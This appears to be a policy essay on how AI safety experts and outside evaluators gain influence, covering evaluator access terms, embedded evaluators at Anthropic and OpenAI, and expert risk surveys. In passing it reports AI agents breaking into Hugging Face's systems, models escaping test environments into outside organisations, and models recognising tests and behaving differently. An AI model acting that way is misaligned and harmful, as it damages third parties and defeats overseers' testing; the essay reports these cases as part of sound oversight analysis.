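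Experts' agreement is weaker evidence when their beliefs have a common origin, although a forecast can still be right even if a donor paid for it and the forecaster's friends all agree with it. Suppose that *n* experts estimate the same risk, and that the errors of any two of them have a correlation of *r*. Averaging their estimates is then only as accurate as averaging *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. With a thousand experts and a correlation of 0.1, that is about ten. The 0.1 is only an illustration, and the arithmetic applies to economists or climate scientists as much as to AI researchers. Still, a minister who hears that a thousand specialists agree may have much less evidence than she thinks, even if all of them are honest.

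### A small world and a proposed remedy

People who work on AI safety share this concern about groupthink. Transformer argues that the field left universities partly to escape slow journals and tight budgets, and gave up outside scrutiny in the process. Many researchers now publish first on preprint servers or LessWrong, an online forum. They often live in London or the San Francisco Bay Area, where their colleagues, friends, partners and funders overlap.

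Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, defends the speed. He told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, a very long time in AI. An evaluator who waits that long may be describing a model that nobody uses any more. But publishing faster means fewer outsiders check the work. Specialists in language processing complain that newcomers to interpretability, the study of how models work internally, keep rediscovering existing methods. Other researchers warned that studies of "scheming" by AI systems could repeat the mistakes of ape-language research 50 years ago, because a close-knit group that expects rogue behaviour may find it too readily.

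Eric Drexler, a long-standing writer on advanced AI, objects to the assumption that any sufficiently capable AI system will resemble an animal, with a single point of view and a drive to survive. He says this assumption "approaches dogma". If he is right, a shared, unexamined premise could lead many experts to agree that AI will resist human control.

In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) proposes, as a remedy, eight principles for research that makes claims about safety, including independent verification and a structured account of what remains uncertain. Journals, funders and laboratories would score papers on a three-level scale, and a four-level disclosure ladder would let researchers withhold dangerous or commercially confidential details. The aim is to make safety claims easier to check, not to certify that a model is safe.

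In a separate pilot study, Navaie checked ten papers from the field for such practices. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim, though nine discussed limitations or remaining risks. Navaie coded the papers alone, and the sample was so small that the true share with independent verification could be as high as 28 per cent. The pilot also had no comparison group from the rest of machine learning, so it can't show that insularity caused the lack of checking.

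The rules would also take extra work to follow, and a team that adopted them when others didn't could fall behind its competitors. Navaie treats this as a coordination problem for institutions to solve. A funder as large as Coefficient Giving could help by making independent checks a condition of its grants. But if the checkers came through the same training programmes as the people they check, they might catch careless errors and still miss a premise like the one that worries Drexler.

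### Who gets heard

If networks explain influence, an expert's training, employer and city should help predict whether officials consult her, after allowing for the quality of her research. Alumni of donor-funded programmes would get more meetings than equally accomplished sociologists who study automated welfare decisions. Donors' priorities would also appear in official work after a delay. If the main funders moved their money from loss of control to unemployment, officials should hear more about unemployment a few years later, once newly trained staff had reached their posts.

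Elections would help distinguish this explanation from the demand view. If officials simply choose the experts they want, a change of government should quickly change whose ideas count. Ideas should last longer if networks spread them, because former fellows in permanent jobs keep writing memos for the next administration. In 2026 the Trump administration sidelined CAISI but adopted a form of the pre-release testing CAISI had done, which is at least compatible with the network view.

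The network view also differs from Haas's theory about what happens when experts turn out to be wrong. Haas expected them to withdraw from the debate, but people whose salaries, friendships and reputations depend on a field have reasons to stay. If a widely cited forecast of human-level AI failed and the forecasters revised their beliefs or officials stopped consulting them, that would support Haas's account. If the forecasters instead kept their grants and invitations without changing their minds, their influence would probably depend more on the network than on the evidence.

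## The case that AI companies control what outside evaluators can do

Even an evaluator with generous donors and allies in government can't test an unreleased model unless the developer agrees. Most of the evidence it needs is inside a handful of companies: the models, the records of how they behaved during training, and the employees who noticed something odd. Some critics therefore hold an access view, in which evaluators have about as much influence as companies find useful, because companies have the final say over who gets access, what evaluators may examine and how much the public can read.

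### How evaluators got in

METR first worked with AI companies in early 2023, when it was still a project of the Alignment Research Center. OpenAI let the team try several versions of GPT-4 before release, and Anthropic shared Claude 2. METR couldn't fine-tune GPT-4 (train it further for a particular task) and never had access to the final version, which could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems. OpenAI acknowledged in its GPT-4 report that nobody could reliably judge the released model's risky abilities until METR had fine-tuned the model and tested the final version.

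METR corrected people who took it for an auditor, saying that it had not audited either model or provided "meaningful oversight". A nondisclosure agreement covered the work, so METR had no right to tell outsiders what it had found. Nobody formally expected the results to inform a decision about release. METR called the projects informal pilots or research collaborations. Its priority was to work out how to evaluate models well, so that governments, companies or other testers could use its methods.

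METR probably had more effect in those years by proposing responsible scaling policies than by running tests. Under such a policy, a company sets out in advance which safeguards each dangerous ability in its models would require. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* credits METR with introducing the proposal. METR needed nobody's permission to make it, but offered the policies as a first step for worried companies to take by themselves, so each company wrote its own thresholds and could rewrite them later.

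Government institutes then joined the private testers. OpenAI says in *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* that work by CAISI and UK AISI, including on safeguards against biological misuse, led to "concrete improvements in our systems". Companies also began including outside findings in the reports they publish with new models. But the companies still decided how long testers had with a model. Apollo Research and UK AISI got less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues noted in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026).

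### What a tester can see

Besides time, evaluators need information about how the company built and tested the model, and access to the model itself. Charnock and colleagues describe three levels of model access:

- black-box access, in which evaluators send the model queries and read its answers, sometimes along with its written reasoning
- grey-box access, which adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it gives to possible next words
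- white-box access, in which evaluators can examine all of the internals and fine-tune the model.

An evaluator with little access can easily miss a dangerous ability. When a model declines to design a virus, it may be unable to do so, or it may have learned to refuse. Evaluators have trouble telling which from the answer alone, but they have a better chance if they can read the model's reasoning or try a version without the refusals.

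Time matters for the same reason. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task on 5 per cent of attempts, an evaluator who can make only 20 attempts has about a 36 per cent chance of never seeing it succeed. With 100 attempts, that chance falls below 1 per cent.

More access also reduces false alarms. A model may appear to succeed because of luck or a flaw in the test, like the misconfigured router that helped the models in UK AISI's Zero Energy network. Evaluators with more time can repeat the test and look for such flaws. If they also know which safeguards the company will use, they are less likely to report a dangerous capability that customers could never use.

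Companies have reasons to limit evaluators' access. A tester with grey-box access might be able to work out a model's size and design, and one who works for several companies could carry secrets between them. Charnock and colleagues think companies could manage these risks with methods from other industries, such as temporary accounts and secure rooms for reading documents. But they concede that these methods take staff time, and that some software for inspecting models privately is still too slow or cumbersome to use reliably at scale.

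Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but the code doesn't define the term, except to say that it may mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or "more innovative" processes. Charnock and colleagues match these phrases to packages built around black-box, grey-box and white-box access. This is their interpretation, and a company could argue that query access alone is appropriate.

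Even complete access to a finished model may come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks arise long before release, while a company is training a model or using it internally. Many risks also depend on the company's own procedures, such as whether it monitors the model everywhere it runs. And a model may recognise a test and behave differently. Apollo had an interest in this conclusion because it hoped to become an embedded evaluator, with staff working inside a company. But the July break-in at Hugging Face supports the argument. OpenAI's agents carried out the attack during development, so no test of a finished model could have caught it.

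### Whether evaluators help the companies

Some of the people who fear AI most want evaluators to stop altogether. An adviser to ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, has argued that evaluations are harmful and deserve no further money or attention.

The adviser argues that a test prevents harm only if somebody has to act on a bad result. In a published account of how its work would make AI safer, Apollo assumed that regulations would require outside audits and action on worrying results. The adviser replied that no such regulations existed, so a company could read a worrying report and release the model anyway. Meanwhile, testing had taken up people and money that could have gone into campaigning for rules.

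The adviser also thinks evaluators put the burden of proof on the wrong side. Leading researchers have warned that AI could cause human extinction, but they disagree widely about how likely this is and how to prevent it. Given this uncertainty, the adviser would make companies prove that their research is safe before they continue. Evaluators instead let companies carry on until an outsider shows that a particular model is dangerous, and charities or taxpayers pay for the testing. Evaluators also cannot certify that a model is safe, and UK AISI says that this is not the purpose of its tests.

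The adviser's remaining complaint is that evaluators aren't independent. Companies decide whether and when evaluators get access, and what they must keep secret. The adviser says insiders reported that they couldn't criticise a company publicly without risking that access. Careers may have a similar effect, because evaluators who might want a job at an AI company have a reason to soften their criticism. People do move between the two. METR's chief executive had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Jade Leung, UK AISI's technology chief, had led OpenAI's governance team.

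Others in the field answered each of these points, saying that AI laws did exist in Europe, several American states and South Korea, and that evaluators had often helped to get them passed. Lawmakers also find it easier to require a test when somebody already knows how to run it. This answers part of the complaint, since the EU code now refers to outside evaluation. But Apollo had also assumed that regulations would demand action after a bad result, and a rule that makes companies admit testers doesn't make them stop when the testers find a problem.

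One defender of the evaluators' tactics compared the burden of proof for AI with that for medicines. American drug makers didn't have to prove that their products were both safe and effective until 1962, after decades of weaker rules and a public outcry over one disaster. In this view, evaluators are preparing for a stricter system that nobody can yet get through a legislature. The defence is reasonable, but it won't satisfy someone who thinks the first AI disaster could be too severe to recover from.

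The same defender pointed out that financial regulators hire from banks because few other people understand banking, and thought it fairer to judge evaluators by their decisions than by their former employers. The insiders' fear of losing access is a more serious concern, but it is hard to check because the insiders are anonymous and the effect would be criticism that went unpublished.

### What 17 experts said about industry influence

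Companies can also influence officials directly, whatever the evaluators find. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) studies this influence in the United States and defines "regulatory capture" as policy that harms the public interest and results from industry influence. The definition covers companies that weaken rules and companies that use rules to hold back competitors, as David Sacks accused Anthropic of doing.

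The researchers held 17 interviews in January and February 2024. They spoke to a current and a former congressional staffer, five academics or researchers, and people at six American and four European civil society organisations. They didn't approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. Each interviewee saw a table of ways industry can influence policy and said which mattered most for AI.

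| Kind of influence | What companies do | Interviews that raised it |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steer debate towards some problems and away from others | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobby and meet officials | 13 |
| Academic capture | Direct research agendas or promote particular researchers | 10 |
| Information management | Choose which facts officials learn | 9 |

Information management is closest to the access view, because a company that restricts an evaluator also restricts what officials can learn. Wei and colleagues also list the danger that a company grows so close to its auditors that the audits stop working, and this danger now looks more pressing.

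Most interviewees did not think American AI policy was already captured. The majority worried that capture would lead to weak rules or none, and only three discussed companies using regulation to affect competition. The numbers reflect what a small group of experts had noticed, not how often each method changed a policy. The table of methods may also have prompted some of their answers.

### Who runs the tests

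An evaluator can also depend on whoever supplies its computers, money and data. In a study of this wider problem, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, ask four things about any evaluation:

- power: who decides what to test and how to score it, and who controls the computers, data, money and models?
- access: on what terms can the evaluators use these resources, and for how long?
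- adequacy: is the test rigorous, and does it suit the place where people will use the AI system?
- independence: can the evaluators choose what to test, publish the results and continue the work without anyone's approval?

Adan and colleagues applied these questions to 12 evaluation projects concerning Africa between 2022 and 2025. In four, outsiders controlled the resources and most or all of the design, while Africans mainly supplied data, language skills or test questions. In five, African researchers led the design but didn't control what they needed to run or continue the tests. In the other three, African researchers led the design and at least partly controlled the resources.

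A community of African researchers designed Uhura, a test of scientific knowledge and truthfulness in six African languages, but they ran it through OpenAI's and Anthropic's online services, using free credits from OpenAI. Several co-authors worked for OpenAI. The researchers saw only the models' inputs and outputs, and the companies could have ended their access. By contrast, Sunbird AI in Uganda used a foundation grant to test speech recognition in two African languages, and no AI company could withdraw the resources it used.

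Evaluators who controlled only the design never had more than partial independence. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that this is partly true by definition, because they count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. None of the 12 projects had documented access to a model before its release, so their findings came too late to influence the decision to release it.

Adan and colleagues examined three joint tests by an international network of government AI institutes to find out whether these researchers were dependent because African institutions have less money or because of how institutions divide the work. The network's ten members are mostly in rich countries. Britain and Singapore helped to lead all three tests and ran models in each. The United States and Japan each led one test and ran models in one. Australia ran models in two tests, and France, South Korea and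 the EU's AI Office did so in one. The published reports don't record Canada or Kenya running any models.

In the February 2025 test, Kenya's institute annotated and analysed answers in Kiswahili. By July it had a larger role, writing ten new tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation. But Singapore's institute ran those tasks on its own platform and supplied the scoring guides. The automated scorers disagreed most often with human reviewers on Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. So Kenyan staff were well placed to notice mistakes in Kiswahili but had little control over the scoring.

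Canada's similar role suggests that money is only part of the explanation. The study relies entirely on public documents, which may describe the leaders' work more fully than everyone else's. Kenya may have run a model even if no report mentions it. The documents also can't show whether Canada and Kenya wanted a larger role or had agreed to specialise in languages.

The joint tests also suggest that companies' control over access is only part of what limits outside evaluators. In the first two, the institutes tested models whose weights anyone could download, including Meta's Llama 3.1, so no company could have refused them access. Even so, a few institutes ran most of the tests.

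### From testing models to investigating incidents

Evaluators had a different job after the Hugging Face break-in. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, documented what OpenAI's agents had done. METR then began investigating incidents in which Anthropic's Claude models got out of test environments and into outside organisations' systems.

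An investigator starts with an actual incident, so a company can't easily dismiss the danger as hypothetical. METR reads transcripts of what the agents did, interviews employees and studies the training conditions that might have encouraged the behaviour, all of which requires the company's help. OpenAI helped METR enough for it to produce a public report on an embarrassing failure, which counts against the idea that companies let evaluators find only what suits them. But Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack, so OpenAI could hardly have kept it secret.

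In October, after the investigation, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive company information. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said it remained committed to working with independent assessors. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak, and evaluators learn much less from employees who are afraid.

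### Evaluators move in

In September 2026 Dario Amodei pledged to embed independent evaluators in Anthropic, and Sam Altman quickly promised the same for OpenAI, with "employee-like access" to internal systems. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Reuters reported in October that both companies had sought significant control during negotiations over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic then became more flexible, a person familiar with the talks said.

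On 15 October Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun work. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or details of how the company designs its models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require redactions in narrow categories it defined beforehand. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what the company removed.

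These terms are far better than those METR had in 2023, and in the autumn METR used them to disagree publicly with Anthropic. But Anthropic's redactions still prevented outsiders from checking part of METR's reasoning.

Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture directly for its evaluation work, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the company they assess. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic's fees, but it still has a commercial relationship to protect.

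OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes agreements with four organisations. The company linked the programme to its commitments under the White House accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. California had sued OpenAI the same week, alleging dozens of incidents that showed a loss of control over its AI.

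| Evaluator | What it examines at OpenAI | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine human control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Four months; only employees whom OpenAI approves |
| METR | Unintended behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards success | Narrower than METR's own proposal; a second project awaits agreement |
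| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own tests for unintended behaviour | Six weeks; no publication of results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

The fullest public account of an outside evaluator's terms concerns Apollo Research. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI and may publicly explain the limits of their work. OpenAI chooses which employees they can speak to, though Apollo can suggest names, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI can withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms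 it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

Many researchers thought this fell well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that assessors could not read the company's internal Slack messages. Employees "help you find your blind spots", she said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such arrangements and that it expected to deepen its own over time.

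In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the choice of evaluators but pointed out that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Goodfire's role also looks more like contract work than oversight. He says The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

Anthropic compares its scheme with banking, where regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks. But bank examiners work for the state, and a bank can't choose them or end their stay. Anthropic and OpenAI chose their evaluators, and no law requires either company to invite them back.

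### Has an outside finding delayed a release?

A company might postpone a model because its own staff found a problem, because an outside evaluator did, or because both found the same one. The delay is clear evidence of the evaluator's influence only if the evaluator alone found the problem. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* says that outside assessments have shaped the company's deployment decisions. That is plausible, but the company benefits from saying so, and it might have made the same decisions without the assessments.

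The ControlAI adviser knew of no model that a company had blocked, postponed or restricted because of an outside evaluation. That claim is too broad if it covers fixes to safeguards, because OpenAI credits CAISI and UK AISI with some of these fixes. Release dates that changed because of an evaluator are much harder to find.

The nearest case is the suspension of Anthropic's Fable in June 2026. The finding that led to it came from Amazon, not an evaluator, and the model was already public. The episode shows that the state can take a model off the market in response to an outside finding, but it doesn't show that an evaluator could have delayed the release by persuading the company.

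Better evidence would be dated documents showing that a company planned a release date, received an evaluator's report, and then changed the date, citing the report. Embedded evaluators could see such documents but might not be able to publish them, since a company could call a release plan commercially sensitive.

### What the access view predicts

If companies control evaluation, evaluators should learn most about questions that the companies also want answered. A developer has good reason to find out whether its model is deceiving it, but less reason to want outsiders asking whether a manager ignored a warning. OpenAI's four projects fit this prediction well. METR's work at Anthropic fits it less well, because METR can publish findings about the company's practices and incidents, not only about its models.

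If the access view is right, access should also depend on public pressure. Both companies made their pledges after a summer of alarming incidents, and they may grant less access if the public loses interest. Transluce and OpenAI plan a second assessment in early 2027, which would last about eight weeks and have broader access. If that assessment went ahead as planned during a quiet few months, and Anthropic kept METR on after several more critical reports, that would be evidence against the access view. If METR's invitation lapsed after a critical report, the critics would have a strong case, though Anthropic would probably give another reason for the lapse.

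If companies control evaluators through access, evaluators whom the law requires a company to admit should publish more unwelcome findings than those it invited. If they don't, shared training and friendships may matter more than access, as the network view suggests.

METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, which makes it possible to separate these two explanations. Its funders, methods and beliefs are the same in both places, but its terms of access differ. If shared beliefs limit what METR notices, its reports on the two companies should have similar gaps. If access limits it, METR should report much more about Anthropic, where it has more access. The comparison won't be perfect, because the companies have different problems, and a short report on OpenAI could also mean there was less to find.

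## Do AI experts agree on causes, and does agreement move policy?

Most AI experts think advanced AI might do catastrophic harm, and most want more research on preventing it. They agree much less about how the harm would happen. This matters for Haas's theory because he expected experts to gain influence from shared beliefs about causes, and experts can share alarm without sharing those beliefs.

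### What the surveys measured

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. Its fourth survey, published in September 2026, reports answers from December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the group emailed 19,874 people who had published in one of six leading venues in 2023. About 10 per cent replied, and the analysis included 1,580 responses.

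The best-known question is how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" (2023 wording, reproduced in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026). The median answer was 10 per cent, up from 5 per cent a year earlier, and the mean was 18.3 per cent.

This question leaves the cause open, so someone who fears an engineered virus and someone who fears a machine that nobody can switch off can both answer 10 per cent. In 2023 AI Impacts asked some respondents a narrower question, about extinction or disempowerment caused by humans' inability to control advanced AI. Their median answer was 10 per cent, twice the median for the broader question about AI advances of any kind, as Katja Grace and colleagues reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). One cause can't be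 more likely than all causes together. Different people answered the two questions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the answers evidently depend on what a question brings to mind.

When AI Impacts asked about particular dangers over the next 30 years, respondents worried most about what people would do with AI. Portfolio reports that 83 per cent had substantial or extreme concern about AI making false information easier to spread, while 46 per cent felt that way about a powerful AI with badly set goals. Respondents disagreed about how fast AI should develop over the next five years, with 34 per cent preferring a faster pace than today's, 29 per cent the same pace and 34 per cent a slower one. The survey probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less in the venues AI Impacts sampled.

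The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, it asked them how likely AI is to directly cause a catastrophe in which more than 10 per cent of the people alive at the start of a five-year period die by its end. In its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert put the chance of this happening by 2100 at 2 per cent if AI progresses slowly and 10 per cent if it progresses rapidly. Slow progress means that AI remains a capable assistant, and rapid progress means that by 2030 it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

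The panel's written comments show more clearly than its medians what experts think causes what. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress would leave society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would frighten governments into acting before a larger one killed a tenth of humanity. That disagreement is about cause and effect in politics, where expertise in machine learning doesn't obviously help.

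Different surveys can also give very different impressions of the same danger. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a Delphi study, in which experts answer in several rounds and can revise their views after seeing the group's. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks. They thought that if current practices continued, 18 of the risks each had a more than 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030, such as a million deaths or losses of $100 billion. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about a lower threshold, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. Its median expert gave this a 62 per cent chance by 2050, and a 25 per cent chance of happening by 2031 if it happened at all. Multiplying the two gives roughly a 15 per cent chance by 2031.

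If 18 independent risks each had a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85 per cent. The two groups of experts can both be right only if the 18 risks overlap heavily, for example because a single cyberattack would count under several headings. A minister who saw only one of these studies would get a poor idea of what experts expect.

Advocates sometimes cite such numbers as evidence that experts agree on a cause. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) claims a "broad consensus" that there is a significant threat of catastrophe from misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its makers didn't intend. Part of its evidence is that 38 per cent of respondents in the 2023 AI Impacts survey saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome. But 38 per cent is a minority, and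 the survey question didn't mention misalignment.

### Same worry, different reasons

Field (2025) asked about causes more directly in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) He emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had written machine-learning papers, and 111 took part. They rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

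| Statement | Share who agreed | Safety researchers' mean | Academics' mean | Industry mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
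| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |

Seventy-seven per cent of respondents wanted researchers to be concerned, and 43 per cent thought the risks were overstated. These figures add up to 120 per cent, so at least a fifth of respondents agreed with both statements. That is reasonable, because a person can think a danger is exaggerated and still want somebody to study it. But a panel that reported only the 77 per cent would make experts look more united than they are.

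Respondents who saw AI as a controllable tool also tended to think that it could be switched off and that its risks were exaggerated. Others saw future AI as an agent that might resist control. Field suspects that much of the scepticism about the risks comes from not knowing the research. Among respondents familiar with "scalable oversight", the study of how people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, 15 per cent thought we can always turn AI off, compared with 41 per cent of the rest.

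Causation could also run the other way, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. Knowing another AI safety term, "instrumental convergence", had a correlation of only 0.23 with rejecting the idea that risks are overstated, which accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation. In a small experiment that bears on his explanation, Field randomly assigned respondents one of four short readings, three of them warnings about advanced technology and the fourth an ordinary news article about AI. None clearly changed their views. A few minutes' reading is a weak test, and only 87 people got that far, but the result gives little support to the idea that sceptics just need to hear the arguments. The sample also included only about ten safety researchers, most of them from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the study.

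Even people who work on AI safety disagree about causes. *Big Picture AI Safety* reports interviews with 17 of them, held between March 2023 and February 2024. Seven broadly accepted the story in which an AI with the wrong goals seizes power, and two explicitly rejected it. Some emphasised extreme inequality or the collapse of institutions. The interviewer chose people partly for their range of opinion and didn't raise every topic with all of them, so the numbers don't show how common each view is in the field. Opinion was similarly mixed in a Cybernews poll of 103 researchers in October 2026. Most saw the greatest danger in how people use AI, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), but 64 per cent thought it at least somewhat plausible that a self-improving system would become a major risk to humanity within five years.

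### Four links in an argument

A made-up example shows how a panel can agree on every step of an argument and still not agree on the argument. Suppose that the case for a safeguard has four links:

1. Companies will build AI that outperforms people at most tasks.
2. Some of these systems will pursue goals that nobody intended.
3. People won't be able to stop them in time.
4. The result will be a catastrophe.

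Suppose also that 80 per cent of a panel accepts each link. If accepting one link is unrelated to accepting another, 41 per cent accept all four links (0.8 to the fourth power). If the same people accept every link, 80 per cent accept all four. If a different fifth of the panel rejects each link, only 20 per cent do. The 80 per cent measures how many panellists accept a link, not how likely the link is to be true.

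A summary could therefore say "a large majority of members accept each step" when anything from a fifth to four-fifths of the panel accepts the conclusion. Field's clusters suggest that more than 41 per cent of a real panel would accept all four links, because people who accept one link tend to accept others. A panel can easily find the actual figure by asking its members about the whole argument as well as its parts. It could then publish how many members accept all four links and which link the most members reject. If most of the doubters reject link 3, a minister knows that it would be worth paying for a convincing test of whether people can shut down an AI system.

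The safeguard can also have more support than this argument does, because people may want the same measure for different reasons, as in the earlier example of vetting customers. Committees often reach agreement this way.

Similarly, two experts who both put the probability of AI catastrophe at 10 per cent may disagree about every component of that estimate. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) breaks the probability into four components and shows how different values for them fit the estimates of well-known experts, which range from zero to nearly 100 per cent. The paper acknowledges that its figures for the components are rough guesses.

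Panels can also confuse a forecast of agreement with a forecast of events. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel what share of members would later choose "rapid progress" as the best description of AI in 2030, then reported the answers as the probability of rapid progress. An expert can be certain that a quarter of her colleagues will choose "rapid" and still give rapid progress a much higher or lower chance than 25 per cent. The institute corrected its report after a reader pointed out the mistake, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

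### Easier agreement on research

Experts agree much more easily on what to study. In May 2026 Singapore convened researchers to set priorities for AI safety research. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the resulting 2026 Singapore Consensus. They included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and Huawei, from government institutes in Britain, Japan and South Korea, and from the campaign group ControlAI.

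They agreed, for example, that researchers need tests that still work when a model can detect that it is being tested, and better ways to remove dangerous knowledge from models that anyone can download. They also made society's resilience to AI failures and misuse a main area of research, because attempts to prevent harm had left gaps.

It is impressive that people from both Huawei and OpenAI put their names to the document, but the contributors described it as a scientific consensus on research priorities, "not a policy document", and they didn't have to agree on how likely any harm is. Researchers who disagree about whether AI will escape human control can still agree that they want a good test for it. In the AI Impacts survey, 72 per cent of respondents likewise wanted more safety research, but no pace of development had majority support.

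In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), Rishi Bommasani, a computer scientist at Stanford, distinguishes generating evidence, synthesising it and forming a consensus. Researchers generate plenty of evidence, and the International AI Safety Report synthesises it and notes where experts already agree. But Bommasani knew of no established process in which researchers who disagree argue until they either agree or can say exactly why they don't. He wrote the paper before the UN set up its scientific panel, and later thought the panel's role was still unclear.

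He wants NeurIPS, a leading AI conference that more than 16,000 people attended in 2024, to take on the job. It could start with a standing working group, a track for papers that weigh conflicting evidence, and public debates with surveys of researchers before and after. He suggests starting with two narrow questions: which tests of a model are good enough to use in law, and whether the computing power used in training is a sensible way to decide which models a law covers.

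Bommasani responds to two likely objections from researchers. The first is that a scientific conference should stay out of policy. He replies that NeurIPS already accepts papers on AI policy, that its scope has always expanded, and that his two questions depend more on technical expertise than on ideology. The second is that AI researchers are too divided. He replies that climate scientists also disagreed vehemently before years of work through the IPCC, and that people who disagree about which risks matter most can still agree on better measurement or on how to reduce their uncertainty.

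These are good reasons to try, but they mostly show that researchers could agree on how to study a risk. Agreeing on its size is harder, and AI experts disagree most about the extreme risks. Bommasani concedes that seeking consensus can lead a panel to play down extreme possibilities, because members agree more easily on what they can estimate with numbers.

### Does hearing about agreement change minds?

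Most of the experimental evidence on the effects of expert agreement comes from studies of how members of the public think about climate change. The psychologist Sander van der Linden and colleagues set out the "gateway belief model" in *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief* (2015). In this model, people who learn that scientists agree first correct their estimate of how many do. They then become more likely to believe that climate change is real, caused by humans and worrying, which makes them more willing to support action. In an experiment with about 1,100 Americans, the researchers told some participants that 97 per cent of climate scientists had concluded that human-caused climate change is happening. They reported that the results fitted the model.

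Dan Kahan, a law professor who studies how people's values affect what they believe about science, reanalysed the data in *The "Gateway Belief" Illusion* (2017). He found that people who had seen the message didn't differ significantly from the control group in their beliefs about climate change or their support for action. The message had mainly changed their estimate of what scientists think. Kahan also expects people to discount experts whose conclusions threaten their political group, in which case announcing a consensus could widen the divide.

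Larger studies since then suggest each side was partly right. In *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024), Bojana Većkalov and colleagues tested the 97 per cent message on 10,527 people. It raised people's estimates of scientific agreement by 0.47 standard deviations, enough to move an average person past about 68 per cent of the control group. Its effects on beliefs about climate change were only 0.06 to 0.10 standard deviations, and it had no direct effect on support for public action. The message worked better on people with right-leaning views, which counts against Kahan's fear of a backlash.

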